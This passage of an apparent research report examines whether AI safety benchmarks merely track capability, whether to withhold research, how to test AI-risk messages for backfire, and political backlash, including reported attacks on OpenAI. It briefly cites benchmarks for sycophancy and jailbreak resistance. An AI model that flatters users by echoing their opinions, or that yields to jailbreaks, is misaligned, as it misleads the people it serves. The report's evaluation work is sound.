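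Next they ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, then without ties

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

If the two lists of five models differ only in the order of the top two, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.9. ρ ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite rankings. In the table, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

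| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long passages | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Answering hard science questions | 0.78 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts meant to defeat safeguards | −0.31 |
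| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the ability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely track general ability, so a company could train a bigger model and advertise the higher score as progress on safety. If a fellowship's papers mostly report gains on such benchmarks, its funder should ask whether ordinary progress in general ability would have produced the same gains.

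A high correlation means that more capable models tend to score higher on the benchmark. It doesn't show that the papers sped up AI, because a method that raises the score might leave capability unchanged. Researchers could check this by applying the method to one model and measuring its safety and capability before and after. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, since a test that produced random scores would also have a low correlation.

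The correlations are also imprecise. Ren and colleagues call anything below 0.4 low, but with 26 models a correlation of 0.4 has a 95% interval from roughly 0 to 0.7. Wang and colleagues had this problem when they tested whether models could recognize harmless records of an AI agent's actions as harmless. The correlation with a general knowledge test was 0.85 for their first nine models and 0.16 for 20. With a score that also gave credit for spotting dangerous records, the correlation for the 20 models was 0.71. The choice of score can therefore determine whether a benchmark seems to measure safety or ability.

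Newer studies raise doubts about whether the benchmarks are labeled correctly. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing often ranked the models quite differently. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, yet it is often the only bias result that companies report for new models.

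Researchers have not settled whether more capable models are safer overall. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how inclined models are to use dangerous capabilities, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general ability. The essay *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that as models have become more capable, they have also become better aligned on several measures, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. Both could be right, because they concern different kinds of behavior.

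### Reviewing papers before release

A program could also look for these effects before it publishes. The clearest public example is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), which adopted a policy of keeping its research private by default because of worries about capabilities. Ngo praises it for this.

*Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* finds no general answer and recommends weighing how much each result would help alignment against how much it would help capabilities. A commenter on the post doubted that interpretability deserves special caution and would hold back only work that raises a specific suspicion. The commenter's rule seems more practical for a fellowship, because its members need publications to get jobs.

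Secrecy has drawbacks for a research group. In a comment on Ngo's post, Jan Kulveit wrote that a Prague group discussed ideas in early 2023 for getting better results from language models, such as giving them space to write out their thoughts. The group did not publish the ideas because doing so would obviously have advanced capabilities. It got almost no credit for this, and had trouble keeping people and raising money. Marks adds that secrecy slows science because other researchers cannot check or build on the work.

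Keeping a paper private at an AI company may not prevent it from speeding up capabilities. Marks now publishes less, partly because some of the work reveals how Anthropic trains its models and some makes models more valuable. Publishing work that makes models more valuable would mean arguing with colleagues who want to win the commercial race or who worry about speeding up competitors. But Anthropic can still use what it doesn't publish, so reviewing papers before publication mainly keeps the advances from competitors.

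Reviewers would also hold back many harmless papers. Suppose 1 paper in 100 would speed up AI noticeably, and reviewers catch 80% of those but also flag 10% of the rest. They would stop about 12 harmless papers for every harmful one. A short delay, or sharing the paper privately with other safety researchers, would make these mistakes less harmful. The program could keep a dated record of what it held back. If other researchers usually publish the same ideas within three months, holding papers back gains very little time.

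## Testing whether messages about AI risk push people away

Campaign groups try to influence far more people than fellowships and research groups do. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that ControlAI paid for a YouTube video that got 1.6 million views and sponsored an episode of the science show SciShow that got 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute, another AI safety group, has funded 30 projects to make such content. One video did poorly until its maker changed "blackmail" to "murder" in the title, and it went on to get 10 million views.

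A video's view count only measures how many times people started it, so it would be the same if half the viewers decided that people who worry about AI are cranks. But messages are probably the easiest part of AI safety programs' work to test, because a campaign can randomly assign thousands of people to see a message or not and ask for their opinions the same day.

### How a randomized message test works

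Suppose a campaign wants to know whether its two-minute video warning that AI could cause human extinction raises support for a law requiring a license to build the most powerful systems. The campaign first recruits people who resemble the public it hopes to persuade, usually through a survey company that sets quotas for age, sex, region and past vote. Its own followers would be a poor sample, because anyone the message repels has probably stopped following.

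A computer then randomly assigns each person to watch either the warning video or, as a control, an equally long video on an unrelated subject, such as gardening. Comparing the two groups shows the effect of the warning relative to saying nothing about AI. If the control group watched a neutral news report about AI instead, the comparison would show only what the warning adds to the news.

Afterwards everyone answers the same questions about the law. The survey shouldn't ask people whether the video changed their minds, since they may not know and may want to please. *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment*, a study of climate messages, lists two ways researchers can find a backfire that isn't real. They may rely on a single question, which gives a noisy measure, or participants may guess what the study is about and answer accordingly. Asking several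 questions about the law reduces the noise, and mixing them with questions on other subjects makes the study's purpose harder to guess. The survey can also offer people an action to take, such as signing a real petition.

The campaign should ask everyone again a week later, and ideally after a few months, because effects can fade or change direction. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* describes an unpublished experiment in which Skurnik, Yoon and Schwarz gave people a flyer listing myths and facts about the flu vaccine. After only 30 minutes, people misremembered a substantial share of the myths as facts and had become more negative about the vaccine.

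A test needs many people to detect a small harm. If 60% of the control group support the law, the campaign needs about 4,200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 57% in the other group. No fellowship could study that many people, but survey answers are cheap. Wilson, in *Effective AI Outreach*, paid about $126 for 80 people to read a short text about AI risk and answer two questions. At that price, 8,400 people would cost about $13,000. A longer survey with follow-ups would cost several times more, but a group that buys advertising could still afford it.

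### A higher average can hide a loss

The table shows invented results for three messages. The governing party's voters make up 30% of the public, and its politicians will decide whether the law passes.

| What people saw | Support among the governing party's voters | Support among everyone else | Support overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gardening video | 50% | 60% | 57% |
| Message A | 50% | 60% | 57% |
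| Message B | 45% | 55% | 52% |
| Message C | 40% | 70% | 61% |

Message A fails and wastes the money spent on it. Message B backfires. Message C has the best overall result, so a campaign that looked only at the last column would choose it. But it lowers support for the law by 10 points among the voters whose politicians matter most.

A message can repel people who already support its cause. The climate study found some evidence that its message weakened left-wing participants' intentions to help the environment, although researchers usually worry about hardening right-wing opposition. An AI campaign could similarly lose some of its volunteers while winning over people who will never act.

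Looking at many groups produces false alarms, however, so the campaign should name the one or two groups it cares about before the test and recruit extra people from them. A group that makes up 30% of an ordinary sample of 8,400 has only about 1,260 people per condition, which is enough to detect a fall of about 5.5 points but not one of 3 points.

### How often corrections backfire

Much of the fear that messages will backfire comes from an experiment that Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler ran in 2005 with about 130 students. *Nudges in a post-truth world* describes how participants read a mock news article with a real quotation in which President Bush implied that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion. Some versions added a correction from an official report, which said Iraq had no such weapons. Conservatives who read the correction believed more strongly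 that the weapons had existed than conservatives who read the article without it.

*Processing political misinformation* recounts that when Nyhan and Reifler tried the experiment again in 2006, the correction moved conservatives toward the accurate belief. They suggested that the result changed because the war had become less important to conservatives. That could be true, but the first experiment included so few conservatives that chance is at least as good an explanation. The paper also reports two newer experiments that showed no sign of this backfire.

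In 2019, Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter published the largest attempt to find the effect. They chose 52 divisive political issues on which a backfire seemed most likely. They tested corrections on more than 10,100 people and found that none of the corrections backfired.

Research on health messages has a similar history. A 2017 study by Pluviano and colleagues found that some messages meant to correct vaccine myths had strengthened belief in them. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* (Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson, 2023) measured beliefs before the message, immediately afterwards and a week later, and did not reproduce the result. It tested for harm from repeating the myth and from frightening people. The second kind of harm is closer to what an extinction warning might cause.

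Corrections rarely make people believe the false claim more strongly, but this is only partly reassuring for AI campaigns. Unlike a correction, which states an established fact, an extinction warning makes a disputed prediction and usually comes with a request for a new law. People can also accept every fact in a message and still end up disliking the people who sent it, which most studies of corrections did not measure.

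### Voters who stopped answering

Campaigns that ask for a vote are a closer parallel. *Unresponsive and Unpersuaded* (Bailey, Hopkins and Rogers, 2016) analyzes an experiment with 56,000 Wisconsin voters during the 2008 presidential election. The experiment used a follow-up survey to test whether home visits, phone calls and mailings won support for a candidate. The paper focuses on the visits.

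The visits almost certainly did not raise support for the candidate and may have lowered it. Bailey and colleagues reached this conclusion using several statistical methods. They say only that the visits "possibly reduced" support, so people who cite the study as proof of a backlash claim more than it found.

The visits also made people who seldom vote less likely to answer the follow-up survey. This is itself a harm, since a campaign may want to contact the same people again. It can also hide other harm. Suppose canvassers visit 1,000 voters and leave another 1,000 alone, and half of each group support the candidate. The visits annoy opponents but change nobody's mind. Among the voters left alone, half of the supporters and half of the opponents answer the survey, so it shows 50% support. Among the visited voters, half of the supporters answer but only 40% of the opponents do. That is 250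 supporters and 200 opponents, so the survey shows 56% support. The campaign appears to have gained 6 points, but only because fewer opponents answered.

An AI campaign can check whether its warning makes people drop out of the study by reporting how many people in each group finished the video, completed the first survey and answered again later. If the group that saw the warning drops out more often, the campaign should treat the higher dropout rate as a finding and not just analyze the people who remain.

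### The American anti-drug campaign

The US government's National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign showed anti-drug ads to teenagers across the country, so evaluators had no region without the ads to use as a comparison. Robert Hornik and colleagues instead examined whether young people who had seen more of the ads later thought or behaved differently. They interviewed people aged 9 to 18 at home in four rounds between 1999 and 2004, with 8,117 participants in the first round and 5,126 in the last.

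Most of their analyses, published in 2008, found no effect. But at one round, participants who had seen more advertisements went on to have weaker intentions to avoid marijuana and weaker anti-drug norms. Greater exposure in the third round also predicted that more of those who had never used marijuana would have started by the fourth. Hornik and colleagues measured this association with gamma. To calculate it, researchers take every pair of people who differ in both exposure and outcome. If C is the number of pairs in which the person with more exposure also scores higher on the outcome, and D is the number in which that person scores lower, then

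γ = (C − D) / (C + D)

The result was 0.11, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.22. This means that in about 55 of every 100 such pairs, the person who had seen more advertisements was the one who started using marijuana, compared with 50 if there were no association.

Drug Policy Facts' *No Significant Effects from Exposure to Federal Antidrug Media Campaign* quotes a summary by federal auditors, which reports that exposure over the whole campaign had no significant effect on whether young people started using marijuana. Among girls and those aged 12½ to 13, however, greater exposure was associated with higher rates of starting. Drug Policy Facts' *Evaluation Shows Poor Results for ONDCP Youth Antidrug Media Campaign* quotes a possible explanation from the evaluators' official report, which is that a stream of advertisements against marijuana may have led teenagers to think that other teenagers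 were using it.

Exposure to the advertisements was not randomized, so teenagers who saw more of them probably watched more television and may have differed in other ways. The unfavorable results were also small and appeared in only some rounds and groups. The study is good evidence that the campaign did not work but weak evidence that it increased marijuana use.

The suggested explanation is still a useful hypothesis about how AI warnings could do harm. People who watch a video warning that AI may soon be powerful enough to kill everyone also hear that AI may soon be extremely powerful. Some viewers might conclude that their country should build it first or that they should invest in it. A message test could check for this by asking people whether they want their country to win an AI race, as well as whether they are worried.

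### What tests of AI messages have found

Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, ran the most relevant recent trial in March 2026. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a LessWrong post by a tech founder, the trial randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act. Environmental harms scored 100 on its index, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

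A score of 14 does not mean that the extinction text put people off. The top score is exactly 100, which suggests that the index compares the texts with one another, so even the lowest-ranked text could have made people more willing to act. To show a backfire, the trial would have to compare the extinction text with no message about AI, and the post gives no such comparison.

The trial may also have been too small to detect moderate harm. Social Change Lab planned eight conditions in *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, its Manifund application for money to run the experiments. If the trial used all eight, each had about 430 people. With about 26% signing the petition, the trial would have had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 8 percentage points between two conditions, so it could easily have missed a drop in signing from 26% to 20%.

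The post also reports that anger was the only emotion that predicted action. That does not show that a campaign should make people angry, because the trial randomly assigned texts, not emotions, and people who already wanted to act may have been quicker to get angry.

A survey at Harvard University in the same month may be a real example of message C. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) covers 89 people who answered the same questions before and after a talk and discussion about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Their median estimate of the probability that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe loss of human power rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts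 lowered theirs and none raised it.

This could matter a great deal, since officials often ask experts for advice. But if ten such experts attended, 20% is only two people. The survey also had no control group, and people who find the book's claim absurd mostly didn't attend. The event seems to have persuaded interested newcomers, at least while they were there.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest published case against leading with extinction in messages about AI risk. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that tries to raise public concern about AI. They argue that people push away reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans.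 Each participant saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling message in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about extinction did worst.

In this kind of test, a message's score rises when people pick it as the best of four and falls when they pick it as the worst. Each question produces one gain and one loss, so the scores balance out and some messages must score below zero even if all 18 would win people over. The method can therefore rank messages but cannot detect a backfire. One badly worded message can also lower a whole theme's score, as happened with mental health, where a line about AI as a therapist pulled down the average of the theme's three messages.

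People are sometimes wrong about which messages would motivate them. Laura Thomas-Walters, who audited the 17 AI safety talent programs, worked with Extinction Rebellion UK on an experiment that showed different Facebook advertisements for local climate events to more than 350,000 users. LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026) reports that the messages people had said would motivate them were not the ones that worked.

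The best test of whether extinction warnings do harm is Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. It found that the warnings did not draw attention away from AI's present harms, contrary to what critics had argued. The study consisted of three randomized experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about extinction, about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about the benefits of AI. The control group saw no headlines.

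The warnings did what campaigners would want. They raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. The evidence on distraction was mixed:

| Effect of extinction headlines on ratings of present harms | Earlier study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause them, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
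| Their impact if they happen, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The fall of 0.42 is the only hint of distraction. It just missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the third study, where the 95% interval of about −0.2 to +0.4 makes a large distraction effect unlikely. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few misleading results are likely.

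These experiments make it unlikely that extinction headlines lower concern about AI on average, but some readers may still have become less concerned. An average rise of 0.28 could mean that 28 people in 100 moved up a step and nobody moved down, or that 40 moved up and 12 moved down. Participants answered soon after reading, so the results don't show the effect of weeks of warnings. They also don't show what happens when someone first hears the warning from a politician they dislike. The experiments included questions about regulation and a petition, but the published paper concentrates on beliefs about AI.

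Wilson's pilot shows how a weak design can make it very hard to detect reversal, where a message leaves people less concerned. The 100 participants, 20 of them Wilson's friends and family, each read one of four short texts about AI risk and said how it had affected their concern. They could choose "less concerned", "no change" or one of three degrees of "more concerned". Only 2% chose "less concerned", and 79% chose some degree of "more". The pilot had no control group, and participants could guess from the answer options what Wilson hoped to hear. Even if everyone answered accurately, 2 people in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to 7%, or 70,000 people in an audience of a million.

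The tests give fairly good evidence that extinction is a poor theme for getting the general public to act, since it came last in both a British trial and an American ranking exercise, which used different methods. They don't provide good evidence that the theme turns the public as a whole against AI safety. It is still unclear whether it repels particular groups, such as experts or one party's voters, but a campaign could find out for less than the cost of a few sponsored videos.

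### Did concern about losing control of AI fall from 67% to 36%?

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* also claims that the Seismic Foundation surveyed more than 10,000 people in five countries and found that public concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years, despite more communication about existential risk. If campaigners had caused that fall, they would have badly damaged their own efforts.

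Seismic's own publications do not support the claim. Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), the press release for the survey, gives no earlier figure for concern about loss of control. The only 67% in it is the share of parents who would worry if their child developed a romantic relationship with an AI. Trippenbach and colleagues, who describe the same survey in more detail, report that Seismic questioned about 2,000 people in each country in June 2025. One round of questions cannot measure a two-year change, so the earlier figure would have to come from another poll. They also say concern about loss of control is "holding steady" at around 60% in various polls, though they mention that some other polls suggest a decline in concern about AI harms. Perhaps Seismic's full report compares two such polls, or perhaps the founder misread a chart. Nobody should repeat the figure without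 finding both original questions.

If the two numbers do come from different polls, the wording could explain the whole gap. Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI* gives the results of a single survey of 1,509 Americans in the summer of 2025:

| Answers counted as "concerned" | Share |
|---|---|
| Extremely | 31% |
| Extremely or very | 58% |
| Extremely, very or somewhat | 85% |

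A pollster who counted all three answers one year and only "extremely" the next would report a fall of 54 points even if nobody had changed their mind. Differences between countries, or between phone and online surveys, can also shift the figure. Sampling error is minor by comparison. With 2,000 people in each poll, the 95% interval for a fall from 67% to 36% would be 28 to 34 points.

Polls are comparable when they ask the same question of the same kind of sample. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) did this with about 1,300 American adults in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. Polls over longer periods show rising concern about AI in general. TechSpot (2026) reports that the Pew Research Center found 52% of American adults more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, up from 37% in 2021. Gallup (2026) found that 41% of Americans under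 30 did not trust businesses at all to use AI responsibly, up from 29% a year earlier. These polls make a collapse in concern harder to believe, but they don't rule it out, because people could worry more about AI in general and less about losing control of it.

Even if concern really fell, the messages may not have caused the fall. Over the same two years, hundreds of millions of people got used to chatbots, no AI system escaped human control in a way that ordinary people noticed, and stories about jobs and teenagers' chatbot companions competed for attention. Concern might have fallen to 30% without the campaigns, in which case the campaigns would have raised it by 6 points. For the same reason, campaigners can't take credit for the rise in Pew's figure.

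A campaign could separate its own effect from other influences on opinion by choosing at random where to advertise. Suppose it randomly picks 40 of 80 similar towns for its advertisements and asks residents of all 80 the same question about AI risk before and after. If the share who are concerned falls from 67% to 36% in the towns with advertisements and from 67% to 31% in the others, the best estimate is that the advertisements kept concern 5 points higher than it would have been. If the share in the other towns falls only to 41%, the advertisements probably pushed people away.

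## Measuring political backlash to AI safety advocacy

A campaign can win public support for a law and still make it less likely to pass, for instance by prompting opponents to organize or by giving politicians a reason to distrust everyone who supports it. Testing messages on the public can't detect this harm, because it depends on how a few hundred legislators, officials and donors react, often over months.

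In September 2025 the AI policy writer Anton Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, predicted that a popular AI safety movement would probably do more harm than good. The group PauseAI was growing at the time, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares were about to publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Leicht did not object to regulation, but he thought a badly run movement could make AI safety lose the expert credibility and real public support it already had.

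### Leicht's argument and the replies

Leicht argues that useful AI policy keeps changing because the technology does. A movement built around pausing at the level of GPT-4, or around rules for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, would have been stuck by 2025 with a demand that no longer worked. Movements struggle to change their demands because members commit to specific ones and see a change as betrayal. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because they could see from the number of deaths what was working, but there is no such measure for the risk of extinction.

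Activists reply that one broad goal can hold a movement together. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* quotes Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, who says his group welcomes people with any worry about AI as long as they agree with its proposed solutions. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab says the climate movement's mixture of tactics works because its groups agree on the overall goal, but she isn't sure that people worried about AI could agree on one. Leicht's point is strong for technical rules, which go out of date quickly, but weaker for a demand as simple as a pause, provided a pause is still the right policy years later.

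**Capture by other causes.** Leicht says the movement would have to recruit people who are angry about jobs, the environment or technology companies in order to grow. Those causes have more political appeal than preventing extinction and could take over the movement. Politicians could then satisfy it with laws that do nothing about the most severe risks. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI, shares this worry and cites the water use of data centers as an issue the two sides see very differently.

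Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues for accepting this risk. Extinction ranks last among the public's concerns about AI, so safety advocates may need allies to get it onto the agenda at all. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that Congress will pass AI laws in any case, and that organized constituencies will shape them. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that explains extinction risk to the public, wants to approach the subject indirectly, through people's worries about their children and about data centers.

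The two sides disagree mainly about what would happen without a movement. Capture would be a real loss if experts could get good laws passed by themselves, but their record is mixed. They helped to shape President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which the Trump administration rescinded, and the EU's AI Act, which the EU was preparing to weaken by late 2025. A coalition could check for capture by counting the provisions on severe risks in each draft of the bills it supports. If those provisions disappear while the coalition keeps claiming victories, that would support Leicht's view.

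**Support that looks manufactured.** In 2025, 99 US senators voted to remove a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. Leicht believes they did so because they thought the opposition to it was genuine. Much of that opposition came from the populist right, including Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn. If safety funders had already been building a movement on the populist right, he argues, the moratorium's supporters could have dismissed the angry calls as paid for. PauseAI did campaign against the moratorium, but Leicht thinks its part was too small for anyone to use to discredit the opposition.

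Supporters of a movement have told Leicht that votes count regardless of who organized the voters. He answers that politicians care less about 5,000 organized people than about the wider public mood they seem to represent. Opponents do make the accusation he fears. The investor Marc Andreessen has called communication about AI risk "propaganda" funded by "unaccountable dark money", according to Transformer. An experiment could help show whether the accusation works. Researchers could send legislators' staff the same summary of constituents' letters, tell a random half that a national AI safety group had organized the letters, and ask everyone how much weight the letters deserve.

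Leicht thinks moderate AI safety groups could be blamed for what radical ones do. Few people know much about AI safety, so he expects the most visible protesters to shape how the public sees it. Shared funders would make it harder for moderates to distance themselves from the radicals. He accepts that radicals can help moderates when the public sees the two as clearly separate, but doubts the public would see them that way in a movement that safety funders had deliberately built.

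Rogers thinks the effect can be positive or negative. Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads, was unpopular, but Social Change Lab credits it with drawing attention to home insulation and helping moderate groups win policy changes. Cases like this are hard to interpret because radical groups may turn to disruption when moderates are already succeeding.

Leicht would prefer a set of narrow groups, each speaking for one constituency. His model is Encode, a youth group that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material. A scandal in one such group would do less damage to the rest, but this approach means giving up the large coalition that McCoy thinks is necessary.

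### What extreme protest does to support for a cause

Leicht's claim about radicals is the easiest of the four to test, and researchers have run several experiments on it with other movements. In *The activist's dilemma*, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) ran six experiments in which people read about protests for causes such as animal rights, banning abortion and opposing Donald Trump. Some protests were moderate, while in others activists blocked highways or vandalized property. In all six, people supported the movement less when its protests were more extreme. In five, they also supported its central cause less, largely regardless of their own politics.

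In one experiment, some participants read about protesters blocking the road to a Trump rally. *The Activist's Dilemma*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, quotes the finding that support for Trump rose significantly in this group (p = 0.018) and did not change significantly in the other two. This is weak evidence that such protests backfire, because the quoted result does not test whether the change differed between the groups, and it seems to rest on only about 110 people.

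Activists may not notice backlash to their actions. *The Activist's Dilemma*, a paper from Stanford Graduate School of Business, describes a pilot survey of 121 activists. All but seven were at least "somewhat willing" to take extreme action, and they thought it would increase popular support.

### When radicals help moderates

The radical flank effect is how a movement's radical groups change support for its moderate ones. Radicals could make moderates look reasonable by comparison, or make the whole movement look bad. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this effect in two experiments with 2,772 people.

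Participants read about one group and then about a second, moderate group. Simpson and colleagues described the moderate group the same way to everyone but varied the first group's demands and tactics separately. In the climate experiment, the first group wanted to phase out fossil fuels either over 15 years or within one. It either held peaceful marches and teach-ins, or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at their employees' cars.

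The table compares people's ratings when the first group had used moderate tactics with their ratings when it had used radical ones. The two experiments used different scales, so the last column gives each difference in standard deviations.

| What people rated | First group moderate | First group radical | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for the moderate animal rights group | 5.01 | 5.25 | +0.14 |
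| Support for the moderate climate group | 69.3 | 73.2 | +0.14 |
| Willingness to act for the moderate climate group | 48.9 | 53.1 | +0.13 |
| Support for the first animal rights group itself | 3.94 | 2.99 | −0.49 |

Radical tactics slightly increased support for the moderate group. In the climate experiment, a randomly chosen person who had read about radical tactics would support the moderate group more strongly than a randomly chosen person who had not about 54 times in 100. The radicals lost more than three times as much support as the moderates gained. Radical demands had no clear effect on support for the moderate group, and radical tactics did not change people's views on the wider issues.

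Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that the design favors a positive result, because participants read about the two groups one after the other, which makes the contrast obvious. A political opponent would claim that the groups were connected, but nobody in the story did. There was also no condition in which participants read only about the moderate group. The experiments therefore show that moderates look better next to radicals than next to other moderates, but not that a movement gains by having radicals.

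Other experiments have given less encouraging results. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* describes a preregistered experiment in which 8,001 French adults were assigned to a control group or to read about a peaceful march, an occupied office, blocked public transport or damaged infrastructure. The extreme protests reduced support for the protesting group and for climate policies such as a carbon tax, and more extreme protests reduced it more. The experiment found no gain in support for moderates. If the five groups were equal in size, it had about a 98% chance of detecting a gain of 0.14 standard deviations, so this result is evidence against a gain that large.

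*They're going too far* tested 1,407 adults in Austria and found that radicals increased support for a moderate group only when the moderates distanced themselves from the radicals' actions instead of endorsing them. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, found that radicals helped moderates in a British experiment with 485 people. In its American experiment, with 455 people, the main result was lower support for the radicals. A 2025 review by Chamberlain and Madsen, summarized in the University of Hamburg's *Study of the month*, found both positive and negative effects and concluded that negative effects are more likely when radicals use violence.

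Radicals therefore seem most likely to help when they are disruptive but not violent and moderates publicly reject their actions. They are most likely to do harm when they attack people, or when opponents can persuade the public that radicals and moderates belong to the same group. Extreme protest can also reduce support for the policy itself, as it did in France. That loss could easily outweigh a small gain for moderate groups if the campaign wants a law passed.

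These results may not carry over to AI, because most people already knew something about animal rights and climate change, while Leicht argues that they know little about AI safety. Researchers could test his argument directly. One group of participants would read a news report about an attack on an AI executive, and another would read unrelated news. A day later, to avoid exaggerating the contrast, both groups would read about a moderate safety organization and say whether they support it and the law it advocates. Detecting an effect of 0.14 standard deviations would take about 800 people in each group. A third group could read both the attack report and the organization's condemnation of the attack, to test whether the condemnation increases support.

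### Threats and attacks in 2025 and 2026

On November 21, 2025, OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside their offices. *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, a forum post quoting WIRED, reports that police had received an emergency call about a man making threats near the offices. An internal OpenAI message linked him to Stop AI, a group that protests against AI companies. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) names him as Sam Kirchner, a Stop AI co-founder who had disappeared after allegedly assaulting one of the group's leaders. Stop AI says it removed him in 2025. He was still missing in April 2026.

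On April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Federal prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, of the attack. They also allege that he then went to OpenAI's headquarters, struck the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), police found him with a document that argued against AI, called for the killing of AI executives and investors, and listed names and addresses. The complaint quotes his writing about "our impending extinction", according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026).

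Moreno-Gama has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), and in July a judge set a preliminary hearing for August 19. In June, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that police had also been looking for a woman who had phoned the suspect's hotel and whom they considered a possible co-conspirator.

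Within two days of the attack, police arrested two other people for shooting at Altman's house and released them while the investigation continued. Transformer reports that they had no known connection to Moreno-Gama. The shooting has no documented motive, so it should not be counted as a result of AI safety advocacy.

The documented links between Moreno-Gama and activist groups are slight. PauseAI says that he posted 34 messages on its public chat server over two years, none with an explicit call to violence. In one he wrote that it was "time to actually act". Stop AI says that he asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, was told yes, and stopped posting. Both groups say he was never a member, and both condemned the attack. These are the groups' own accounts, and both groups have an obvious interest in playing down any link to him.

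Moderates had already begun to distance themselves from radicals. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, told Goldman that she had expelled Stop AI's two founders because they wanted to break the law. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with Sherman soon after hiring him, when clips emerged of him talking about burning down AI labs. He said he regretted the language. This kind of distancing made the difference in the Austrian experiment, but participants there were told about it. Most people who saw news of the attack on Altman's home have probably never heard of Elmore's decision.

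Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter critical of both groups, told Goldman that constant talk of imminent extinction can radicalize anxious young people even without calls for violence. Transformer replies that decades of warnings about climate change have not produced the violence her argument would predict, and that organizing gives angry people something better to do. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, thinks it is wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups. All of these claims are plausible, and a program can't use its own data to decide between them, because attacks are even rarer than alumni who found AI companies. Investigators can still examine individual cases by finding out what a suspect read, when he read it, and whether he already had violent plans.

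### Industry money in the 2026 elections

The most visible organized opposition has come through super PACs, American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections. Leading the Future, a network that aims to discourage AI regulation, launched in August 2025. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) tracks spending by Leading the Future and by Public First, a rival network that supports regulation. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarizes the main figures.

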